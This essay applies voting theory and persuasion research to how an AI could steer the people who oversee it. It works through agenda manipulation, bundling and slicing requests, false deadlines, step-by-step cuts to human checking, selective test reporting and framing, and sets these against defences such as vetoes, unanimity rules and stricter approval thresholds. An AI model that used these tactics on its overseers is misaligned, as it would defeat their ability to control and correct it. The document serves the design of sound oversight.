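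This example illustrates a general result. When the setter can redistribute a limited resource in this way and no voter has a veto, the setter can always manipulate the decision. If the rule requires no more than a two-thirds majority, three rounds of voting are enough for the setter to get everything it wants. Stricter rules can require more. For example, when four of five overseers must vote in favour, the setter needs five rounds. The small bribes in the example arise because the hours are counted in whole numbers. If the AI can divide the hours as finely as it likes, it ends up giving away nothing.

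Deadlines also help the setter, even though they limit how many proposals it can make. Suppose the four-plan example has no deadline, and the process continues until the panel rejects a proposal or the AI proposes keeping the current plan. If x were in force, the AI would propose w, and a majority would approve. The overseers therefore know that accepting x means accepting w. When y is in force, a majority rejects both x and w, because it prefers y to w. Starting from z, the AI can then get only y.

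The deadline helps the AI because it lets the AI make an offer it can't later revise. If the AI offers x on the last vote, the panel knows it won't have to face w afterwards. The possibility of that final offer affects what the overseers will accept earlier. Ali and colleagues point out that a setter may benefit from creating a deadline where none exists, perhaps by manufacturing a crisis. An AI could do something similar by telling the panel that a processor contract expires on Friday. The overseers would have reason to check whether the deadline was real, even if they found the proposed contract reasonable.

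### Why extreme outcomes take more votes

McKelvey's theorem shows that a chain of votes exists, but not how long it is. Feld and colleagues address this using the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. A median line is one with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. The yolk's centre is roughly the middle of the voters' opinions, and its radius, r, measures how far the group is from having a majority-rule equilibrium. If r is zero, an equilibrium exists and there are no cycles.

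They assume that voters prefer outcomes closer to their ideal points, and show that one vote can never move the outcome more than 2r further from the centre. If the status quo is a distance d from the centre, the outcome after k votes is therefore at most d + 2kr from it. With a fixed agenda and sophisticated voters, the limit is d + 4r, however many options the agenda has.

For Ann, Bea and Cara's decision about shares and checks, the centre of the yolk is at about 41.7 on both scales, and its radius is about 11.7. The original plan is 3.7 points from the centre, and the AI's favourite is 56.6 points away. Two votes could move the panel at most 50.6 points from the centre, so the AI needs at least three to reach its favourite. If the overseers are sophisticated and the agenda is fixed, the limit is also 50.6 points, so the AI cannot get its favourite plan.

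Moving towards the centre is much easier. With an agenda of at most two steps, the setter can reach any outcome that is closer to the centre than the status quo, whether or not the voters look ahead. If the status quo is more than 2r from the centre, the setter can reach the centre in a single vote.

Moving far outward also requires large swings. In the example, the project's share jumps from 35 to 78 in a single vote, and the proportion of its runs that people check rises from 20 to 65 percent before falling to zero. A panel that noticed these swings might well become suspicious.

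Limiting the size of each change makes it even harder to move policy outward. Feld and colleagues calculate the effect when r is 1 and no proposal can be more than 6 units from the current policy. If the policy starts 2 units from the centre, the setter can move it up to 2 units further out in one vote. From 10 units away, the setter can move it only about 0.6 units further out, and from 30 units only about 0.2.

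Another protective rule puts the status quo last. Under normal Anglo-American parliamentary procedure, the final vote is between the status quo and whichever option survived the earlier votes. The setter can then get only outcomes that beat the status quo directly. With the four plans, the AI would get y, because y is the only plan that beats z.

The yolk also limits the power that Ali, Bernheim and colleagues found. Even when their setter adapts its proposals, a chain of majority votes could reach the final outcome in no more steps than there are rounds. The limit of d + 2kr should therefore apply to an adapting AI too, if the overseers judge outcomes by distance. If the yolk's radius were 1, moving 50 points outward would take at least 25 votes. An AI could easily write 25 requests, but the overseers would probably object to voting on that many.

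How much this protects a panel depends on its size. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of voters' ideal points, and probably to shrink as the number of voters grows. Shepsle and Weingast had argued that a setter facing sophisticated voters could usually still get close to its ideal point, but their examples had only three voters. A legislature of several hundred members may therefore be fairly hard to steer, while a panel of three people overseeing an AI is close to the case where the setter is strongest.

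### Evidence from real committees

Theorems about what an agenda setter could do don't show that real groups are easy to steer. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) provides the best-known early evidence. Plott and Levine belonged to a large flying club that planned to choose its fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda, so they developed a theory of how to use it.

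They then tested the theory in laboratory experiments. They concluded that controlling the agenda can be enough to control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", but that nobody yet knew the limits of that range or the exact principles behind the influence.

Communication may be one of those limits. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) accepts that the agenda can strongly affect which option a committee chooses when it eliminates options one by one, but notes that the evidence is clear only for experiments that severely restricted conversation between members. Members who can talk might discover that they all prefer an option the agenda is about to eliminate.

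This matters for how a laboratory organises its panel. If Ann, Bea and Cara each approve requests separately through software, they resemble the committees in those experiments. If they meet before voting, they could notice that all three prefer z to w. Talking wouldn't solve the whole problem, because Cara would still be tempted to vote for y at the end.

A majority-rule equilibrium also seems to matter in practice when one exists. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978) compared the choices of experimental committees with the predictions of models from economics, sociology, political science and game theory, and the equilibrium consistently predicted those choices best. This supports the view that a panel is much safer when one option can beat all the others. However, the committee members were people with fairly fixed preferences, and none of these experiments had an AI setting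 the agenda.

### Vetoes and single overseers

*Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* notes that the instability described by the chaos theorems extends beyond simple majority rule to all "non-collegial" rules, meaning those under which no individual's consent is necessary. A panel of five that needs four votes to approve a request is still open to manipulation, although the AI may have more trouble finding proposals that will pass.

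Giving Ann, Bea or Cara a veto prevents the AI from getting its favourite plan. Any change of plan then needs a majority that includes the member with the veto. If Ann holds it, she refuses every change because she likes z best, so z stays. If Bea holds it, she allows the AI to move from z to y and from y to x, but she blocks w. If Cara holds it, she accepts y, her favourite, and refuses any further change.

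But a veto doesn't necessarily protect the rest of the panel. In this example, each overseer gets her favourite plan when she holds the veto, so some of the AI's power has passed to her. If Bea has the veto, Ann and Cara end up with x, although both prefer z. A veto also brings back the problem of a bad reversion point.

A single overseer who ranks the plans consistently can't be led round a cycle. If she approves y over z, x over y and w over x, she must also prefer w to z, so a series of approvals can't leave her with a plan she likes less than the one she started with. To get such a result, the AI would have to change what happens when she refuses, mislead her about the options, or avoid asking her. She can be led round a cycle if her ranking is inconsistent, which can happen when she compares plans on three criteria and prefers whichever plan is better on two of them.

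## Does splitting or bundling questions change the answer?

An AI can also change a panel's answer without offering any rival plans, by deciding whether to ask one question or several. Suppose the laboratory deploys a new scheduling system only if the tests are sound and the rollback works, meaning that engineers can restore the old system if something goes wrong. If both conditions hold, nothing else stands in the way. Ann, Bea and Cara review the plan and reach these views:

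| | Are the tests sound? | Does the rollback work? | Should the laboratory deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bea | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the AI asks about the two conditions, each passes by two to one, so the plan goes ahead under the laboratory's rule. If the AI asks about the plan itself, the panel rejects it by two to one. Each reviewer is consistent, and none changes her mind. As in a majority cycle, different pairs of reviewers make up the majorities, but here the panel is considering only one plan.

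Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because it can arise when a three-judge court's verdict depends on two separate findings. The theory that grew out of it concerns courts, governments and boards, so applying it to an AI's questions is an inference.

### When earlier answers bind later ones

In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2002; journal publication 2004), the philosopher Christian List worked out when the order of such questions matters. In his model, a person or group considers a series of questions one at a time. If earlier answers imply an answer to the next question, they accept it, even against their inclination. Otherwise they follow their inclination, which for a panel can be the majority view. This reasonably describes a court that follows precedent, or a government that would lose money or credibility by reversing itself.

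The reviewers' decision then depends on what the AI asks first:

| Order of questions | What the panel ends up accepting |
|---|---|
| Tests, rollback, plan | The tests are sound, the rollback works, deploy |
| Plan, tests, rollback | Don't deploy, the tests are sound, the rollback doesn't work |
| Plan, rollback, tests | Don't deploy, the rollback works, the tests aren't sound |

In the second row, the panel has rejected the plan and accepted the tests, so it must conclude that the rollback is faulty, although Ann and Cara think it works. Engineers might then spend weeks repairing the wrong thing.

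List proved that two orders can produce contradictory answers to a question if and only if some of the inclinations imply "yes" and others imply "no". This is true of the panel, because its majorities on the two conditions imply deployment but its majority on the plan opposes it.

Bea could defend herself by giving a false answer. If the AI asks about the conditions and she says the tests are unsound, that condition fails and so does the plan. She gets the decision she wanted, but the record now contains a finding she doesn't believe. List showed that no member of a majority-vote panel has a reason to do this when the order makes no difference, as long as members prefer results closer to their own views.

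Changing how the panel counts votes doesn't fully solve the problem. List proved that if a method counts votes question by question, gives members equal weight and always settles every question, it can't rule out these effects for every combination of consistent views. A panel can prevent contradictory results by requiring a large enough majority. For three questions such as these, that majority must be more than two-thirds, which means seven votes on a panel of ten but all three on a panel of three, so Ann, Bea and Cara would settle none of the questions.

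The problem also disappears if the reviewers fall in the same order, from most to least favourable, on every question. If Cara doubted both conditions, that order would be Ann, Bea, Cara. The majority would then agree with Bea on every question, and its answers would be consistent because hers are.

### Leaving the real question out

In List's model the group eventually considers every statement, but an agenda setter may be able to leave some out. Franz Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, gives the example of a central bank whose chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise. The chair knows that two of the board's three members disagree, so he drops the question and instead asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth would cause inflation. Each question gets a "yes" from a different pair of members, and the two answers together imply that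 prices will rise. Dietrich leaves the chair's motive open, since the chair may sincerely believe that inflation is coming.

Dietrich then asks which voting methods would prevent this. He assumes that the members' own judgements stay the same whichever questions they face, and that the group's answers must be complete and consistent. An agenda setter can't reverse any answer that the group gives explicitly if, and only if, the method meets two conditions:

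- *Independence*: the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question.
- *Coherence*: when the agenda setter adds questions, there is always some way for members to answer the new ones that leaves the original results unchanged.

If the questions concern how to rank three or more options, the only method that meets these conditions and respects unanimous views is to let one particular member decide everything.

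The deployment decision is easier. Suppose the panel counts a condition as met only if all three reviewers say so, and approves the plan only if all three support it. Everyone supports the plan exactly when everyone accepts both conditions, so the AI gets the same answer whether it asks about the plan or about each condition. Here the plan fails because Cara doubts the tests and Bea doubts the rollback. However the AI words the question, the panel has to require unanimous agreement that the condition is met. Otherwise, the AI could ask whether the tests are flawed and treat anything short of a unanimous "yes" as clearance.

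Even with this method, the panel's answers imply that neither condition holds, although all three reviewers believe that at least one does. If a limited trial needed only one of the conditions, the AI could get the trial approved by asking whether at least one holds, or blocked by asking about each separately.

Protecting implied answers as well as explicit ones is almost impossible. Dietrich proved that, with more than one issue, it requires either that one member decides everything or that the answers never depend on what the members think. A weaker standard protects explicit answers and only those implied answers that every member shares. It also puts one member in charge, unless there are at most two issues or the questions are *nested*, meaning they form a series in which a "yes" to one implies a "yes" to the next.

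Questions about a single number are nested. If the three overseers want the project to get 30, 50 and 70 percent of the computing budget, a majority will say yes to "at least 40" and a majority will say no to "at least 60", whether or not the AI asks about any other figure. The AI could still gain by asking only about 40 and treating the "yes" as permission for 80.

### One overseer with several criteria

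Putting one person in charge avoids these problems only if that person's views are consistent. List describes somebody who believes that young people should be free to plan their own lives, and that this rules out compulsory national service. He also believes that national service would reduce crime, and that this would justify it. He rejects national service if he starts with freedom, but supports it if he starts with crime. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) uses the same model to explain why the way somebody presents a choice can affect the answer.

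Inconsistency can also come from a sensible-looking way of comparing options. Suppose the laboratory's overseer ranks three plans on cost, safety and speed:

| | Cost | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

If she prefers whichever plan is better on two of the three criteria, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she also drops the loser of each comparison, the AI can make any plan win by saving it for the last comparison. If the AI asks about A and B first, she drops B and then chooses C over A. Starting with B and C makes A the winner, and starting with A and C makes B the winner.

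*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) argues that we should expect such circles when people choose by many criteria. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) describes May's informal test, in which 62 college students compared three hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The choices of 17 students formed a circle, all in the direction that the two-out-of-three rule predicts. The other 45 students were consistent, and 21 of them ranked the partners by intelligence.

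Most of the students therefore avoided the trap, and an overseer who noticed a circle would probably want to correct it. But an AI might make the trap more likely by listing, for each pair of plans, which one is better on cost, safety and speed.

The overseer can remove the effect by weighing all the criteria on one scale. Suppose she scores each plan out of ten, with higher scores better, and counts safety twice:

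| Plan | Cost | Safety | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 3 | 25 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 8 | 24 |

These scores give the same rankings as before, but B now wins whatever order she compares the plans in. A plan's total doesn't depend on which other plan she compares it with, so if B's total is higher than C's and C's is higher than A's, B's must be higher than A's. The two-out-of-three rule loses this consistency because it ignores margins, counting B's one-point lead over C on safety the same as its four-point lead on cost.

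The scale only helps if the AI doesn't control it. If she double-counted cost instead of safety, A would win, and if she double-counted speed, C would win, each with 25 points. Bar-Hillel and Margalit warn that a single scale can hide a cycle when it doesn't suit the choice. An overseer who can't say how much safety is worth in money may be inventing the weights.

Grouping can change the answer even when there are only two options. In an example from Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, one person compares two candidates, X and Y, on three issues, using five criteria such as experience and expertise. The table shows which candidate is better in each case:

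| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Better on most issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| Criterion 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| Criterion 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| Criterion 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Criterion 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Better on most criteria | Y | Y | Y | |

X wins on three of the five criteria, but Y wins on all three issues. An AI summarising these 15 judgements for an overseer could accurately report either result. If the overseer counted all the judgements equally, Y would win nine to six however the AI grouped them.

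### Bundling

A consistent overseer can still lose out when the AI combines several requests into one. Suppose better backups are worth +10 to her and letting the AI skip reviews of small changes is worth −6. If the AI asks separately, she approves the backups and refuses the other request. If it offers them only as a package, she approves both, because the package is worth +4 and refusing is worth 0. This is the setter model again, with the unwelcome part taking the place of a higher budget share. Unless she can strike out parts of the package, the AI can keep adding unwelcome ones until it is barely better for her than refusing.

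*Slicing and Bundling* (Câmara and Eguia, 2017) models a legislature in which the proposer can both slice policies into parts and combine the parts into bills. The legislature can only accept or reject each bill.

With a panel, a package can pass even if every part of it would fail alone:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +5 | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Bea | −2 | +5 | −2 | +1 |
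| Cara | −2 | −2 | +5 | +1 |

Each part alone loses by two votes to one, but the package passes unanimously and benefits everyone, so bundling isn't always harmful. Splitting can be harmful too. If we swap every gain and loss, the overseers would unanimously reject the package, but each part passes by two votes to one when voted on separately, and all three overseers end up one point worse off.

Looking ahead doesn't help the overseers here, because the values of the parts add up. The last part will pass whatever happened to the others, and the same is then true of the earlier parts. No overseer can gain by voting against a part she likes unless the others agree to do the same.

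### Approving one step at a time

Early decisions in a series can make a later one unavoidable. List gives the example of a government with three members, each of whom wants to increase a different two of the three budgets for education, health and defence. All the members oppose higher taxes but agree that increasing all three budgets would require them. If they vote on spending first, all three increases pass by two to one, and the government has to accept a tax rise that every member opposes. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the rise, approve more money for education and health, and have to refuse the increase for defence. A member who cares most about defence would therefore want to vote on taxes last.

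A single overseer can get into similar trouble by ignoring small differences. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe an employer who prefers the candidate with the higher IQ score, but treats close scores as equal and then prefers the more experienced candidate. He would choose a candidate with a score of 117 and three years' experience over one with 120 and none, and a candidate with 115 and seven years over the one with 117. But he would choose the candidate with 120 over the one with 115, because a five-point gap is too big for him to ignore. The psychologist Amos Tversky found people who seemed to use such a rule, and he correctly predicted their circular choices.

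The laboratory's overseer might likewise approve a cut of two percentage points in the share of runs that people check, because it saves money and seems too small to matter. After ten such cuts, people would be checking 20 percent of runs instead of 40, a reduction she would have refused if the AI had proposed it all at once.

Consistency doesn't protect her if she can't see what a step will lead to. Suppose moving the laboratory's logs to a new system looks worth +1 to her, but will break the backup software. Replacing the software will be worth −6, and going without it −9. If she learns this only after the move, she will approve the replacement too and end up at −5. Each approval is reasonable given what she knows at the time, but she would have refused the two together.

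She also needs to judge each step by what it adds to what she has already approved. Access to stored passwords and access to the internet might each be worth +2 to her, but an AI with both could leak the passwords, making the combination worth −10. She would approve both requests if she considered each alone, but if she keeps track, she sees that the second would take her from +2 to −10 and refuses it.

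An overseer can't be led into a series of steps that she would have refused as a whole if she ranks the overall results consistently, knows where each step leads and keeps track in this way. She can't be led round a cycle of plans for the same reason. But she may still miss a better result. If internet access were worth +3 and password access only +1, the AI could ask for password access first and leave her with the smaller gain, unless she knew the other request was coming or could withdraw her first approval.

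## How far can framing and selective reporting move an overseer?

An overseer needs good information to judge what a request will lead to, and much of it will come from the AI. The AI can change her decision by choosing what to report, even if everything it tells her is true and she reasons perfectly. It may also change her decision by wording the same facts differently. Economists have calculated how much selective reporting can change a perfect reasoner's decisions, and psychologists have measured how wording affects real people.

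### Misleading a perfect reasoner

Suppose the AI sends the laboratory's overseer a series of plans. Both know that 30 percent of such plans are safe, but she can't inspect the plans herself. She approves a plan if she thinks it is at least 50 percent likely to be safe. The AI wants her to approve every plan.

With no further information, she refuses them all. If the AI runs a test that separates safe plans from unsafe ones perfectly, she approves 30 percent. But the AI can do better with a weaker test, which every safe plan passes and three in seven unsafe plans also pass. For 100 plans, the results are:

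| | Safe plans | Unsafe plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fail the test | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The overseer approves the 60 plans that pass the test, and half of them are unsafe. She hasn't made a mistake, because a plan that passes is 50 percent likely to be safe. She may even know exactly how the test works and why the AI chose it.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant. The judge knows that only 30 percent of defendants are guilty, yet the prosecutor's choice of investigation leads her to convict 60 percent of all defendants. Applying the example to an AI that reports to human overseers is an inference.

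The method works because correct reasoning constrains only the average of the overseer's beliefs. Before the test, she thinks each of 100 plans is 30 percent likely to be safe. Afterwards, she thinks each of the 60 that passed is 50 percent likely to be safe, and she is certain that the 40 that failed are unsafe, so the average is still 30 percent. The AI has arranged the results so that a pass makes her only just willing to approve a plan, because any extra confidence would not help the AI.

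She gains nothing from this test. If she refused every plan, she would be right about 70 of them. With the test, she is right about the 30 safe plans she approves and the 40 unsafe ones she refuses, which is also 70. With a perfect test, she would be right about every plan. As in the setter model, she ends up no worse off than if she had ignored the AI, but the AI gets all the gain.

A more cautious overseer is harder to exploit. Suppose a fraction p of plans are safe, and she approves a plan only if she thinks the probability that it is safe is at least t. When p is below t, the AI can get her to approve at most a fraction p/t of plans. If approving an unsafe plan is nine times as bad as refusing a safe one, she should set t at 90 percent. If 30 plans in 100 are safe, the AI can then get her to approve only about 33, of which about 3 are unsafe.

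This gives an overseer a reason to hold to a stricter standard than her values require. If she counted both kinds of error equally but could credibly insist on a 90 percent chance that a plan is safe before approving it, the AI would have to choose the better test, and she would be right about nearly 97 plans in 100. Holding to that standard would be difficult, because a plan with a 60 percent chance of being safe would tempt her to make an exception.

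The AI also has to know how confident the overseer must be to approve a plan. Robertson studies a judge who dreads convicting an innocent person and shows that the prosecutor can gain even if this aversion is extreme, as long as he doesn't underestimate it. If the laboratory's overseer required 60 percent confidence and the AI used the test above, she would refuse every plan.

### Why the AI has to bind itself

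The AI's success depends on *commitment*, which means it must choose the test before it knows the result and must not be able to hide or alter the result afterwards. In the laboratory, separate software could enforce this by running the test the AI chose and sending the result straight to the overseer.

Suppose instead that the AI examines each plan privately and then labels it "safe" or "unsafe". It might promise to label only three in every seven unsafe plans "safe", but it would have an incentive to label the other four "safe" too. An overseer who understood this would learn nothing from the label and would refuse every plan, including the 30 safe ones, so the AI would get no approvals instead of 60. If she trusted the AI anyway, it could get all 100 plans approved.

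An AI can sway an overseer even if it only partly commits to its announced test. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a central bank that sometimes issues an honest official report and sometimes issues whatever message a political leader chooses, and the reader can't tell which it is. Suppose the laboratory's AI keeps to its announced test 80 percent of the time and otherwise writes "safe". It can announce a stricter test that only two in seven unsafe plans pass. With the false reports included, three in seven unsafe plans will still look safe, so the overseer will still approve 60 plans.

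But if the AI's reports follow its test less than four-sevenths of the time, more than three in seven unsafe plans will be falsely reported as safe, even if the test is perfect. The overseer will then refuse every plan.

Economists call messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify *cheap talk*. They can still be useful when the sender and receiver want similar things. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, they can reveal everything if interests are identical, but nothing useful if interests are completely opposed.

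*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed the cases between fully shared and fully opposed interests. It showed that a better-informed sender will in effect report only a range that contains the truth. For example, suppose the best share for a project from the overseer's point of view is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100 percent. The AI knows the figure but always wants a share ten percentage points higher.

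If the overseer believed an exact report, the AI would add ten points to it, so exact reports can't be credible. But the AI can credibly tell her whether the figure is below or above 30. She will choose 15 if it is below and 65 if it is above, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the true figure is exactly 30, the AI wants her to choose 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It prefers 15 for any lower figure and 65 for any higher one, so it has no reason to lie.

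She can't get a more detailed report in this example, because each range has to be 40 points wider than the one below it, which is four times the gap between what she and the AI want. If the gap were only two points, the AI could credibly tell her which of five ranges the best share falls in. If it were 30 points, as in the original case where she wants 50 and the AI wants 80, the AI could tell her nothing informative about the best share.

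Closer aims therefore make cheap talk more useful. But Kamenica and Gentzkow found that when the sender can commit, bringing the two sides' preferences closer can reduce how much information passes between them.

### What an overseer can learn from silence

An AI can often leave evidence out but can't easily fake it, because an overseer who has a test log can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of cases where people can withhold information but not lie to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. The best-known result in this field is *unravelling*, the argument that a sceptical reader can force them to reveal the truth.

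Suppose every plan has a safety score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. The AI knows the score and wants the overseer to think it is high. If she assumed that a plan with no reported score was average, or 50, the AI would report every score above 50. But then only scores below 50 would be missing, so she should treat a missing score as 25. The AI would then report every score above 25, so she should lower her estimate again, to 12.5. This continues until she treats a missing score as 0 and the AI reports every score.

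This protection disappears if she doesn't know whether the AI has a score. Suppose the AI has one only half the time and can't prove when it has none. A missing score might then mean that nobody tested the plan, so the process stops at about 41. The AI reports any score above that and hides the rest, and she correctly values plans without a reported score at about 41 on average. She therefore overvalues a plan that scored 5, because she can't distinguish it from plans that nobody tested.

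Unravelling also fails if she doesn't notice what is missing, and noticing is difficult when the AI decides which tests to run. If an unsafe plan has a 30 percent chance of passing a test by luck and the AI runs the test five times, it will have at least one pass to report about 83 percent of the time. She could discount that pass if she knew about the other runs, but the log she receives is genuine and doesn't show them. It is even harder for her to infer anything from a question the AI never raises, because she doesn't know it was left out.

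The AI can also avoid having unfavorable results to hide by not running the tests that would produce them. An overseer who sees every result may therefore still be swayed by the AI's choice of tests, as a judge can be swayed by a prosecutor's choice of investigation.

### The same facts in different words

Wording has no effect in any of these models. A perfect reasoner would treat two equivalent descriptions alike, but people often don't. In the best-known demonstration, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people.

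One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and taking a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group faced the same choice described in deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first group, 72 percent chose the certain option, compared with 22 percent in the second.

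*CoBRA* (2025) summarises the general pattern that people avoid risks when they see outcomes as gains and accept risks when they see outcomes as losses. It also describes a study in which people were more likely to buy insurance when researchers presented the risks as possible losses. In the laboratory, a failing storage system might threaten 600 experiments. An AI that wanted the overseer to gamble on a complete recovery could tell her that the safe repair "loses 400 experiments" instead of "saves 200".

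The 50-point gap in the original experiment is larger than the usual effect. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 1998 review of many framing studies by Anton Kühberger, which found the effect robust but moderate. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) compares people with language models and includes an experiment in which students could open cards with more information before they chose. Students who opened at most one card showed a 19-point gap between the two wordings, while those who opened more showed no clear gap.

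Overseers may not be able to remove the effect by reading more. The students decided how many cards to open, and those who opened more may have been careful readers who would have resisted the wording anyway. Each topic also appeared with only one wording, so differences between topics could have contributed to the gap.

Critics have also questioned whether the descriptions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, and it leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. A reader might suspect that someone who mentions deaths is giving a warning. On this view, some people who respond to framing are making sensible guesses about the speaker. An overseer who makes such guesses about an AI's report could still be misled, because the AI may have chosen its words for their effect.

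Giving the decision to another language model doesn't necessarily help. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, the gap between gain and loss wordings stayed within ten points in only 6 of 18 comparisons where models could open cards, and two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. Another 2026 study, cited there, found reasoning models largely insensitive to gain-loss framing, so the result may depend heavily on the model.

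### Pre-selected and useless options

An AI can also influence a choice by making one option the default. In a 2003 online experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42 percent agreed, but when they had to opt out, 82 percent stayed in. Switching took only a click in both cases.

This differs from the effect of a bad reversion point, because the person choosing could have either option. If the AI had already entered 80 percent in its request form, she might leave it there even though she was free to type 50.

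People also tend to favour an option because it is already in place. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) adapts three tests of this tendency from the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, including one about allocating a budget. An AI could exploit this tendency by calling its preferred allocation "the current plan".

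Adding an option that nobody should want can help too. Suppose the overseer is choosing between plans A and B, and the AI adds C:

| Plan | Computing hours saved | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4% |
| B | 20 | 1% |
| C | 35 | 5% |

Plan C is worse than Plan A in both respects but better than Plan B in one. Adding it should make no difference to the choice between A and B, but its presence makes A look good by comparison. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that adding such a decoy could make people more likely to choose the option that was better than it in both respects.

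Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option draws people to a similar but better one, was hard to reproduce when people saw pictures or experienced the options instead of reading numbers. That limits the effect's importance in shops, but it is less reassuring for an overseer, who will often choose from a table of numbers that the AI has prepared.

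### How AI summaries change decisions

An AI can change how the facts look without aiming at a particular decision. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, 2025) reports that language models' summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in about 26 percent of cases, such as from neutral to negative, and gave too much weight to the beginning of the text in about 10 percent. The study used product reviews and news interviews, and most of the models were small or old by 2026 standards.

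According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, researchers asked 70 people whether they would buy products such as headsets and radios. People who read a model's summary of a review said yes in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for people who read the original.

The 32-point difference is large, but the researchers deliberately chose summaries with rare, extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In an earlier version of the work, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found that only 1.4 to 2.2 percent of product summaries went from negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less likely to buy. The experiment therefore shows the effect a badly distorted summary can have, but provides little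 evidence about typical summaries.

This distortion can be hard to correct. When Alessa and colleagues made one model give equal space to the beginning, middle and end of a review, its summaries covered the whole text better. But the share of them that leaned too heavily on the beginning, by the researchers' measure, rose from 7.0 to 15.1 percent.

*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com in which AI summaries of hotel reviews increased purchase rates. Users also read fewer detailed reviews and looked at more hotels. An overseer who likewise read less detail about each request would get through more requests, but she would be less likely to find out when a summary was wrong.

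For contested questions, the effects look smaller. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about public health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. Reading a summary moved people's attitudes towards its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a small effect.

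The summaries had less influence on what people said they would do or which policies they supported. Summaries that stressed harms moved policy support by 0.23 standard deviations, but those that stressed benefits had no clear effect. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes only slightly, and the difference was clear only for summaries that stressed harms.

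### Biased advice about a budget

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the laboratory's budget decision. In it, 299 American Democrats and Republicans each acted as a city's mayor and divided money between four services. Each participant made a first allocation, discussed it with a language model and then made a final one. The researchers had secretly instructed some of the models to favour liberal or conservative positions.

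The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, among people whose model opposed their own politics:

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with a conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with a liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Some of these changes might have happened after any conversation. The clearest differences from people who used a neutral model were in education and veterans' services for Democrats, and in education and public safety for Republicans. People who recognised that the model was biased were no less influenced by it, although people who knew more about AI seemed slightly less affected. Neither finding shows cause and effect, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign who recognised the bias or who knew more about AI.

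In the setter model, moving the overseer's ideal by five points can move the outcome by ten. Suppose the reversion is 30, her ideal is 50, and the AI's ideal is 80. If the AI persuades her that 55 is best, the most it can get rises from 70 to 80, which closes the 30-point gap between their original ideals entirely in the AI's favor.

80 is 30 points from what she originally wanted, while refusing would have left her only 20 points away. Persuasion can therefore defeat her veto, just as a false description of the reversion can. No experiment has tested this combination.

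### AI against expert persuaders

The models in those experiments were old, and some weren't trying to persuade anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that were trying to persuade people. Across four experiments, 6,923 people in Britain had 18,978 text conversations with a person or an AI, without being told which.

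In the first three experiments, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Persuaders chosen randomly from the public could win £10, and the other human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics and had three weeks' notice.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions | AI's additional effect |
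|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
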